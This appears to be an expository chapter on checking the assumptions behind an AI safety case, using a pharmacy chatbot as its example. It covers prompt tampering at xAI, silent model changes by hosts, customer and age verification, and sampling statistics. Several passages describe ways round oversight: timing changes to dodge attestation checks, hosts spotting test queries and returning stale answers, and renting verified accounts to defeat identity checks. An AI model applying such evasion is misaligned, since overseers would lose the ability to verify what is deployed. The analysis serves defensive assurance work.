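The best-known prompt changes involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI provides, hosts and deploys Grok, so it could see every part of the deployment. Even so, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody bypassed the company's review process and changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, according to the xAI statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had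 also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

Less than two months later, it happened again in a different way. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of Grok, and the update added old instructions to the model's input. One of them was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

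Approved changes can cause trouble too. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists this as one of three changes behind weeks of complaints. None of the three changes touched the API or the model's weights. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make answers shorter, then reversed the change on 20 April because the quality of the code had suffered. The company had started to investigate complaints in early March, but its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and it took weeks to connect them with changes it had made itself. A pharmacy chain that lowered reasoning effort to shorten its customers' wait could easily have the same difficulty.

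The host can change how a model runs even when the settings in the request stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults of this kind. In one of them, from 5 August 2025, about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same server, so some users got much worse service than the average suggests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it didn't reach Bedrock until 18 September.

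Another fault, a compiler bug, sometimes made the server drop the most probable next token during sampling. The answer could then come from the wrong distribution even if the request specified the approved temperature and top_p and the server applied both. If the dropped token had been the correct number of tablets, the server would have sampled a wrong number instead.

A model's name can also be reassigned to a different model. In January 2026, the commercial host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports detecting the switch from outside and then finding it in the host's public changelog. A provider can do the same with its own model names.

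### How often hosted models change

To measure how often LLM APIs change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They requested one token in return, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the leading candidates. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods. They reported a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

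The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate of the ten hosts, at 2.2 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, though their true rate could be as high as about 0.43 (at 95 per cent confidence). All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. When the researchers asked some of the hosts about the changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

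Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. The 2026 method doesn't need them. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place at temperature 0. An unchanged model keeps alternating between the two, but even a tiny change to the weights can make it settle on one. Of 53 endpoints followed for 23 days, 8 changed persistently, which would be about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so the higher figure doesn't show that hosts have started to change their models more often. The 2026 method depends on a very low temperature, which deployers can't set on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

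Both rates probably understate what a pharmacy's provider should expect. The 2026 count includes only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have left out the 16-hour change in July 2025. The researchers also sent their queries straight to the hosts, so they couldn't have detected a deployer editing its own system prompt.

### How much time a schedule leaves uncovered

Suppose that changes arrive at random at an average rate of r per day and that the provider checks every T days. Each change lasts until the next check, which finds and reverses it. The probability that at least one change has arrived by t days after a check is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaged over the whole interval from 0 to T, this gives the share of time that the deployment spends out of configuration:

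1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

When rT is small, the result is close to rT/2, because a change goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The table applies the formula to the two measured rates and to a rate of one change every 90 days on average. The 90-day rate may be more realistic once the chain's own edits are included.

| Time between checks | 0.86 changes a year (all 189 endpoints) | 2.2 changes a year (Fireworks) | One change every 90 days |
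|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 7 days | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 30 days | 3.5% | 8.5% | 15% |
| 1 year | 33% | 60% | 76% |

For the pharmacy, even small shares matter. The provider has promised at most 1 conversation with dangerous advice per 100,000. Suppose the model gives such advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations while it is out of configuration. With one change every 90 days, monthly checks would allow about 15 such conversations per 100,000. Daily checks would allow about 0.55, which is still more than half the promised limit.

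The formula assumes that the checks catch every change. If a daily test catches a change only half the time, the average change lasts a day and a half instead of half a day, and the uncovered share rises from 0.6 to about 1.6 per cent. Anthropic's regular evaluations in August 2025 missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Any delay between discovering a change and repairing it also adds to the uncovered time.

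The formula also assumes that a change lasts until the next check. A change that lasts 16 hours, as Grok's did, has a two-in-three chance of coinciding with a daily check but only about a 2 per cent chance of coinciding with a monthly one. Monthly checks could therefore find nothing for a year even if several such changes occurred.

### Changes timed to avoid the check

A deployer that wants to deceive the provider can time its changes to avoid the checks rather than rely on chance. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in tiny networked devices, such as sensors that measure a city's energy use. If the operator checks each sensor's software once a day, malware can falsify the readings and then restore the original software just before the check. Checking at random times doesn't help, because the malware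 can detect the incoming request and erase itself. A pharmacy chain that had changed its prompts could likewise restore the verified ones before each check.

The random number in each attestation request proves that the report is fresh, as the literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021) notes, but the provider learns nothing about the hours before the report.

More frequent attestation narrows the gap, but it quickly takes up more of the device's processing time. In an example from De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, malware needs a million processor cycles to infect the device, do its work and erase itself, while one check of 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles. To catch the malware every time, the device would have to run its normal program for less than a million cycles between checks, so it would spend almost 80 per cent of its time checking itself.

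Their solution logs changes as they happen. Whenever anything writes to the program memory, a small circuit records the time where no software can alter it, and every attestation report includes that time. If the recorded time is no later than the last update the operator approved, the software hasn't changed since that update, however long ago the previous check was. The researchers proved the design secure against software attacks and built it for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory. The design doesn't log changes to data, though, and a system prompt is data that a server can reload at any time. A version for the pharmacy's servers would also have to log every new prompt.

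A customer who gets a signed record for each answer, as in the *PAL\*M* prototype, doesn't need a history, because the record covers that answer. But if the server hashes the model only once per session to save time, the provider relies on the protected memory to keep the model unchanged until the session ends.

### What it costs to narrow the gap

A provider that hosts the model can check the configuration on every request. Comparing a prompt with an approved text takes very little computation, and checking every request leaves no interval in which an unapproved prompt could be used. If xAI's servers had rejected any prompt that didn't match an approved one, the edit of May 2025 would have had no effect, unless the same person could also change the list of approved prompts. The comparison has to be the last step before the full text goes to the model, for the same reason that a program should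 check a file after opening it. A check on the stored prompt alone could have missed the instructions that the upstream code added in July 2025.

The comparison cannot catch faults that occur after it. The Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers had the right model name and would have passed it. To find such faults, the host has to test the answers from its live servers, and Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations on them continuously.

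The chain can also include external monitoring of the host. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint with log probabilities (at GPT-4.1 prices) and about $0.52 with tied tokens, so price is hardly an obstacle. A host could recognise the test query and keep returning the old answer, although Chauvin and colleagues think being caught doing so would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

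Version pinning means requesting a specific version of a model, usually identified by a date or number, that the host promises not to change. A pinned model doesn't receive improvements, including any that make it resist new jailbreaks. Pinning fixes the model but not the software and hardware that run it, and it lasts only as long as the host offers that version. Together AI redirected a model name that included a version number. In the 2025 measurements, the endpoint for OpenAI's dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no change between June and December, while a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure changed once. The method can't distinguish a change to the model from a change in how Azure ran it.

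Change notices are easy to publish, but they are only as complete as the sender makes them. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May 2025, yet Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history doesn't include the line about offending people that xAI blamed in July. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, because the manual process clearly wasn't adequate. Even an automatic notice covers only the changes it was built to report. Anthropic couldn't have announced the Sonnet 4 routing error in early August 2025, because nobody there knew about it. For the pharmacy, the provider could require the chain to give notice before it edits the prompt, which would at least catch the edits the chain discloses honestly.

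An expiry date on the safety case limits how long people can rely on the claim after its evidence is out of date. If nobody checks in the meantime, the probability that the configuration is still intact after t days is e^(−rt), where r is the average number of changes per day. This probability falls below 90 per cent after nine and a half days if there is one change every 90 days on average, and after about 45 days at the measured average of 0.86 changes a year. At the measured rate, a one-year certificate would have a 42 per cent chance of still describing the deployment on its last day. With a change every 90 days, the chance would be less than 2 per cent.

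Those figures are a reason for short expiry dates, but renewal can take little work. If a check finds the configuration unchanged, the old test results still apply to it, and the provider can extend the date without retesting, unless customers have started to ask different questions. The case should also expire early after events such as a new model version or an edited prompt, much as Buhl and colleagues' sketch lapses after unexpectedly large gains in prompting and tooling.

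After a real change, somebody has to repeat the test of about 300,000 conversations. With a change every 90 days, that would mean four tests a year. The chain could halve the work by saving up its edits and making them every six months. But if one of those edits corrects a wrong dose in the prompt, customers would keep getting the wrong dose until the next scheduled change.

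## Assumptions about users and what customer verification shows

The provider's fourth assumption is that the pharmacy chain's users are adults. New customers arrive every day, so the users can change even if the chain's configuration doesn't. A provider of a more dangerous model may need to assume more, for instance that only trained security staff use it. Providers usually support such assumptions with customer verification, which means checking the identity and attributes of those who get access.

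### Four claims inside "the users are suitable"

The statement that a model's users are suitable combines four propositions:

1. Identity: the customer who holds the account is who they claim to be.
2. Attributes: the user has the required age, profession or employer.
3. Presence: the person typing is the person somebody verified.
4. Good faith: that person means well.

Any of these assumptions can be true while another is false. A nurse can lend her login to her teenage son, and a licensed pharmacist can be planning to poison someone.

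A document check mainly verifies identity. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic accepts only a physical, government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It refuses student IDs and employee badges, so passing the check shows a person's name and date of birth but not their job. To verify the person's job, the provider needs an institutional check, in which an employer, university or professional register confirms that the person belongs to it. An age estimate is a guess based on someone's face or behaviour and doesn't require a name.

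| Proposition | Document check | Institutional check | Age estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes, if the institution checked | No |
| Attributes | Age | Profession or employer | Age, approximately |
| Presence | At the moment of a live selfie | Only if the institution controls its logins | At the moment of a face scan |
| Good faith | No | No | No |

The closest a provider can come to checking a user's good faith is to search the person's record. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that OpenAI has used the verification company Persona to screen new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. This search can only find people already on a list. An identity check can also deter some people from misusing a model, because they know the provider could trace them.

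### The provider knows the business, and the business knows its users

The pharmacy chain's customers never sign up with the provider. The provider can verify the chain's legal name, company registration and payment card, while the chain holds the customers' accounts and perhaps their dates of birth. The assumption that the users are adults therefore depends on one check by the provider and another by the chain.

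Anthropic avoids relying on the second check where the stakes are high. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved organisations access to models with fewer blocks on security work, for use on their own code and systems. A security firm can apply to use this access on a client's behalf if the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report or repaired code. Products that clients operate themselves can't get approval yet, even if the client can only press a button to start a scan.

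Deployers can give a provider some information about their end users without naming them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs have both offered an optional field for a pseudonymous identifier, a string that stands for one end user. The chain might fill it with a random code stored beside the customer's account. If 300 near-identical prompts arrive with the same code, the provider can see that they came from one account and block that account without cutting off the whole chain. In a serious case, the chain can use the code to look up the customer. A random code is safer than a hash of the customer's email address, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match.

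The provider can't learn a customer's age, profession or good faith from the code. A customer who opens five accounts has five codes, and Ansari includes attacks in which one user spreads queries over many apparent users among the threats to be handled by monitoring. The chain also fills in the field itself, so it could send one code for everybody or a new one with every request. The provider would probably notice either, since a busy pharmacy chain has many customers, but it would have trouble noticing subtler mistakes.

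Some of the best evidence on how well businesses check their customers on someone else's behalf comes from company formation. International standards expect firms that set up companies to find out who their clients are, because criminals use anonymous companies to launder money. *Global Shell Games* describes a field experiment in which the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and asked for an untraceable company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 of these firms in about 180 countries. Nearly half of the replies didn't request proper identification, and 22 per cent didn't request any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Many firms largely ignored even obvious risks, including hints of corruption or terrorism in some of the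 emails.

The experiment measured email replies rather than completed incorporations, so some firms may have asked for documents later. It is also more than a decade old. But an app company has much the same incentive as those firms, because it loses a sale whenever it turns someone away. A provider could copy the method by sending a deployer applicants who should fail the check, such as 17-year-olds working with an auditor. The share who got through would be an estimate of the false-accept rate, which the provider can't get from a written description of the check.

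### What the verified-access programmes check

OpenAI and Anthropic run their most developed verification programmes for cybersecurity, where the same answer can help someone repair a system or break into it. OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could show they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak.

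Individuals who want Daybreak access need a paid plan and must pass an identity check, and OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18. They also need a physical security key, a small device used to log in. The key stores a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief with only the password can't get in. It offers less protection against users who want to share their access, since they can mail the key to someone else. OpenAI also accepts a second physical key as a backup, so two people in different countries could each hold one.

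A business applies to OpenAI for trusted cybersecurity access by filling in a form, and the person who submits it shows a government ID and provides basic information about the company. The terms, which appear in English on OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian version of the application page from August 2026, require the business to warrant that its answers are true and to report any changes. The business may give access only to its own personnel, may not share or sell that access without OpenAI's written consent, and is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. OpenAI therefore verifies the company and one of its employees, and relies on the company's promise for everyone else who uses the access.

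Anthropic's programme has three tiers. An applicant describes its security work and signs a statement attesting to its security controls. Individuals can get only the Defense Access tier. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review every organisation in depth. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the organisation's access or force the organisation to hand it over, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are judgements about future behaviour, based on an organisation's circumstances.

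In addressing whether the verified customer is the one using the model, Anthropic has concentrated on API keys, the passwords that software uses to call a model. Anyone who steals a key can use it. Keys for Defense Access expire every seven days, and by 15 December 2026 members must stop using them altogether and have a form of login that resists phishing.

Neither company appears to have published how often its checks accept the wrong people or reject the right ones, but there is some evidence of both errors. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again, without saying how many there were. A security researcher complained on OpenAI's forum, under the heading *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, of being refused after passing the identity check, although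 Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person at once. That is one person's account, and the refusal may have had another reason. OpenAI's support staff can't override such a decision or explain the checks behind it.

A company that says "we verify our customers" without giving error rates has described a procedure, but outsiders still can't check its assumption about users. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with other safeguards.

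### Accounts under someone else's name

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of some 670 per account, so a single account needn't have looked unusual. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most.

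These are Anthropic's accusations, and the three companies didn't respond when the American broadcaster CNBC asked for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's report. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, told CNBC that some organisations create tens or hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. He thought it was worth slowing them down, though very hard to stop them completely.

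When access to a model is resold, the account holder and the user are different people. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT by forwarding customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. Another reseller, Poison Claude, pooled cloud accounts that had come with free credit and charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at the identity company Okta found it had 881 users. The service assigned each request to one of the pooled accounts, so Anthropic or its cloud partner would have seen an account that belonged to none of these users.

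Stricter identity checks have created a market for help in passing them. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed Indonesians who opened accounts for buyers they never met. "Victoria", aged 24, earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, for registering an account and buying a subscription with an email address and a card that brokers had supplied. Azwa, a student, recruited about 20 others. Some devices showed a face check, and the job ended if the check failed. On 8 November 2026, the Indonesian publication Siberaman counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers who offered help with Claude's identity checks.

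When someone verifies an account and then sells access to it, the ID can be genuine and the face can match it. The seller is an adult in a country where Anthropic sells Claude, so the assumptions about identity and attributes hold. Only the assumption about presence is false, because someone else is using the account. A document check that caught every forgery would still pass the seller. Anthropic could repeat the selfie at random times during use, which would force the seller to stay available, but this would also interrupt honest users.

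The checks do make accounts more expensive. One shop that Cheng found charges a one-time fee of $20 for identity verification. At that price, an operation with 24,000 accounts would pay $480,000, and it would have to pay again for each account it lost. Bans are also common. One Chinese entrepreneur estimated he had lost nearly 20 accounts, and a seller warned buyers that Claude accounts might be banned immediately after passing the check, with no refund. But someone who wants one account for a single crime pays $20 once, so identity checks hinder large campaigns more than lone attackers.

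### Age checks and their error rates

Age is the attribute with the best published measurements. Let 5 per cent of the people who try to use the pharmacy's assistant be minors, and let the chain's age check stop 80 per cent of them while wrongly rejecting 4 per cent of adults. Of 10,000 would-be users:

| | Apply | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Adults | 9,500 | 9,120 | 380 |

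Minors make up 100 of the 9,220 people admitted, or about 1.1 per cent. Nearly half of the people rejected are adults. Taken literally, "the users are adults" is still false, but the provider could replace it with "at most 1.1 per cent of users are minors" and use that figure in calculations. If the model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 2,000 conversations with minors, and minors have as many conversations as adults on average, they account for about 0.54 dangerous conversations per 100,000 conversations overall. Without the check, the rate would be 2.5, well over the promised limit of 1.

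The figure of 1.1 per cent assumes that each person tries once and that no child uses an adult's account. If everyone gets up to three attempts to pass, and each attempt is independent, 244 minors get in and their share rises to 2.5 per cent, which is enough to break the promise. The true share would probably be lower, because repeated attempts with the same face are unlikely to be fully independent. If children use 1 per cent of the adults' accounts, about 91 more minors are asking questions, almost as many as the check let through on the first attempt.

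OpenAI began to roll out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. When the model is unsure, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, which an adult can lift with a selfie. The announcement gives no error rates. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the system had at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. That is lower than the 20 per cent in the pharmacy example, but ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so the same rate across all of them would mean 12 million minors treated as adults. The system also misclassifies adults as teenagers, and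 TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some of them objected on privacy grounds to the steps required to leave teen mode.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tests software from different makers that estimates age from face scans. One of its tests, Challenge 25, imitates a shop that asks anyone who looks younger than 25 for a document. It measures whether the software reliably flags people close to 17 for that check, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*. A false positive is a minor whom the software takes for 25 or older. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST* reports false positive rates from 4.7 to 35.3 per cent in the first round, in 2024. In a later update, the best program's rate was 1.7 per cent, plus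 or minus 1 percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

At 1.7 per cent, the pharmacy's check would let through 8 or 9 of the 500 minors instead of 100. But the chain would have to ask for a document from every adult under 25 whose age the software estimates correctly, and from older people who look young. NIST's *daon 001*, the results page for one program, shows this trade-off by plotting both error rates at different challenge ages. The results apply only if the customer is the one being scanned. A 15-year-old who asks his older brother to do the scan will pass however accurate the software is.

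### A few malicious users among ten million

Screening for bad faith has much worse odds. Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious, and screening stops 90 per cent of the malicious ones. If it wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of the others, it turns away about 100,000 honest people to stop 900 malicious ones. The remaining 100 malicious users are only about 1 in 99,000 of those admitted, but that low proportion is not reassuring, because they are the ones who got past the screening.

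Each minor who gets past an age check adds roughly the same small risk, so stopping 80 per cent of them removes about 80 per cent of the risk. Malicious users vary far more in how much harm they can cause, and those who get past a check are probably the most capable. If 50 of 1,000 malicious users are skilled enough to cause 80 per cent of the harm, screening might stop 890 of the 950 unskilled users but only 10 of the skilled ones. It would then stop 90 per cent of malicious users but reduce the expected harm by only about 35 per cent.

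This argument is strongest when beating the check takes skill. Where sellers offer verified accounts for the price of a restaurant meal, unskilled people who know where to buy one also get through. The remaining group is then less capable on average but larger than the provider thinks, because the 90 per cent figure no longer applies.

### Proposals for verified access and the objections

Several researchers want to extend verification beyond a few special programmes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use deliberately limited models anonymously, require registration and identification for stronger ones, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes restricting access by topic instead. A question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise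 may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone building a weapon, and the text alone doesn't show which. The system would classify each answer and refuse sensitive categories by default. Users could unlock moderately risky categories through an identity check costing under $2 per user. The most dangerous categories would require a professional qualification, such as a biosafety certificate.

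Most people would hardly notice a verification scheme like that. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The scheme would also hinder attackers who break a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts, since they would need credentials to ask the parts too.

Wybitul says that whether such a question is harmful depends on who asks it and for what purpose, and credentials address only who is asking. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder can handle dangerous organisms, but a scientist who intends harm can hold one too. Wybitul expects the identity check to work mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. If a user has rented someone else's identity, though, the trail leads to that other person, for example a student who was paid a dollar and never learned the user's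 name.

Verification also reduces privacy. Wybitul concedes that linking real names to questions creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Persona, not Anthropic, holds the images of Claude users' documents, and Anthropic says it shares verification data with others only when the law requires it. For a pharmacy chain, a record linking a name to a question about antidepressants would itself be sensitive. If the chain identifies each customer to the provider by a random code, the name stays with the chain, but the provider has to rely on the chain's check.

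Verification also shuts some people out. Anthropic rejects digital IDs and temporary paper ones, OpenAI's Daybreak isn't available in every region, and a certificate that exists in one country may have no equivalent in another. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who face such barriers. That may suit a few thousand virologists, but a pharmacy can't review millions of customers by hand, and some of the people who most need free advice about medicines have no identity documents.

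In the pharmacy's case, requiring every customer's passport would probably do more harm than good. The chain could estimate ages from a face scan, let anyone who fails show proof of age at the counter, and send the provider a random code with confirmation that the customer is an adult. If someone periodically tested the check with real teenagers, the provider could use the share who pass in its calculations.

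## Assumptions about the inputs a model will receive

Verified adults can still ask anything they like. The pharmacy's fifth assumption is that customers ask questions like those in the provider's tests. As with the questions about infants, a change in the mix can break the provider's promise even if the model stays the same. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every million routine conversations, such as those about delivery times or how to store a cream, and in 8 of every 10,000 conversations about doses. If 1 per cent of conversations are about doses, the overall rate per million is

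0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 800 ≈ 9

This is just within the promised limit of 10 per million. If 5 per cent of conversations are about doses, the rate rises to about 41 per million. The rate exceeds the limit once more than about 1.13 per cent of conversations are about doses.

Zhao (2026) reports in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. Based on a weighted average of these scores, a user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87 per cent correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59 per cent.

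### The argument from future inputs

The argument that nobody can check an assumption about inputs has three premises:

1. The safety claim concerns future conversations.
2. Any sample of conversations describes the past.
3. Customers are free to ask something different tomorrow.

If so, no sample can show that the assumption holds for the conversations the claim covers.

When a provider makes a claim about the inputs its model will receive, those inputs are all in the future. By December, though, most of the year covered by a claim made in January has passed. The provider can check each completed month if retention rules have let it keep any logs. A check in April comes too late for a customer who got a wrong dose in March, but it can show the provider that it should withdraw the claim. If the provider renews its claim every month, each claim covers at most a month of unseen inputs.

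Samples describe past questions. How much that matters depends on how much customers' questions change, which people can measure. Customers can ask whatever they want, but the provider can restrict which questions the model answers.

### How many past conversations are enough

If p is the true rate of dangerous answers, the probability that n independent conversations contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, this probability falls to 5 per cent when n is about 300,000, which is why the provider needs that many failure-free conversations to verify its promise. In general, the number of failure-free conversations needed is about 3 divided by the rate the provider wants to rule out. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), of OpenAI, use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. With 100,000 conversations, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at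 least one case of a failure whose true rate is 3 in 100,000.

A model that only just meets the limit will usually fail this test. At 9 dangerous answers per million conversations, a sample of 300,000 conversations contains 2.7 dangerous answers on average, and only about 7 per cent of samples contain none. The provider could allow one failure in 474,000 conversations, or two in 630,000, with the same confidence. But it would need around 60 million conversations to have even an 80 per cent chance of showing that a true rate of 9 per million is below 10.

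The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises every dangerous answer. If the grader misses half of them, a clean sample of 300,000 shows only that the rate is below 2 in 100,000. Repeat customers are another problem, because someone who asks ten times about the same prescription may get the same mistake ten times. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses linked in this way can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. If every customer had ten conversations, and failures in the same customer's conversations had a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction would reduce 300,000 conversations to the equivalent of about 107,000 independent ones.

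A record without failures can have causes other than reliable software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that users may happen to have sent a run of easy inputs, or that the procedure for generating tests may never reach the inputs on which the software fails. More failure-free tests of the same kind won't rule this out, so the assessor needs other evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to include doubts about whether the tests are independent in the calculation and still get a cautious bound. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) does something similar for records that lack detail about past failures.

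The provider can make better use of its tests by estimating the model's failure rates separately from the mix of inputs customers send. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides a system's inputs into groups of similar difficulty, estimates the failure rate in each group, and combines the rates over a range of plausible mixes of those groups. For the pharmacy, the provider could measure the failure rates in its laboratory and take only the share of dosing questions from the logs. It could also give dosing questions a much larger share of the tests than they have in customer use and then reweight the results, a technique called importance sampling.

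The share of dosing questions is much easier to measure than the rate of dangerous answers, because nobody has to grade the answers. If 100 of 10,000 sampled conversations are about doses, the 95 per cent interval for the share is roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. With the failure rates given above, that means between 7.4 and 10.6 dangerous answers per million, so the provider could be within its limit or over it. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are about doses, the range narrows to between 8.5 and 9.5 per million, and the provider is within the limit for that period.

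### Testing only what the guarantee needs

"Questions like those in the tests" could mean much more than the right share of dosing questions. Taken literally, it means that the whole distribution of customers' questions matches the distribution of test questions. Suppose the provider describes each question by 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether it mentions a child or names a medicine. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, cite a result for the simplest case, in which every combination of n such features should be equally common. To distinguish this distribution from one at a total variation distance of ε, a tester needs a number of samples proportional to

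2^(n/2) / ε²

With 100 features and a distance of 0.1, this is about 10¹⁷ (100 quadrillion) questions. Regularities in real questions might reduce that number, but 100 features also describe a text only very crudely.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan avoid this problem by testing only the properties of the data that a particular guarantee depends on, an approach now known as testable learning. They pair a learning algorithm with a tester, which must be likely to accept data that satisfy the algorithm's assumption. The tester may also accept data that break the assumption, as long as the algorithm's result is still good.

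The main example is the halfspace, a rule that answers yes if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. The learning algorithm assumes that the data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). No finite sample can confirm this in total variation distance. But the algorithm still works if the data's low-degree moments (averages of the features and of products of a few features) are close enough to those of a Gaussian. For 100 yes-or-no features, a tester can estimate all 5,050 averages of single features and products of pairs from one sample.

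Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, apply the idea to a problem closer to the pharmacy's. Their algorithm receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from the place where somebody will use the classifier. It either rejects, or accepts and supplies a classifier. The definition has two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

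- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error on the new data is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the new data have the same distribution as the training data, the algorithm accepts.

One version compares the low-degree moments of the two sets of examples and rejects if any differ too much. It needs no labels for the new data and no prior assumptions about them. The pharmacy's provider would want this version because it has graded test conversations but only ungraded questions from customers.

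So far, the guarantees cover much simpler systems than language models. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some neural networks, but no one seems to have a version for a large language model. The approach is also slow on some simple problems. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that for one class of rules, called monotone functions, any learner with a tester needs time exponential in the number of features, although a learner without a tester is much faster. Even when a tester accepts a sample, the sample contains only past inputs, and later ones may differ.

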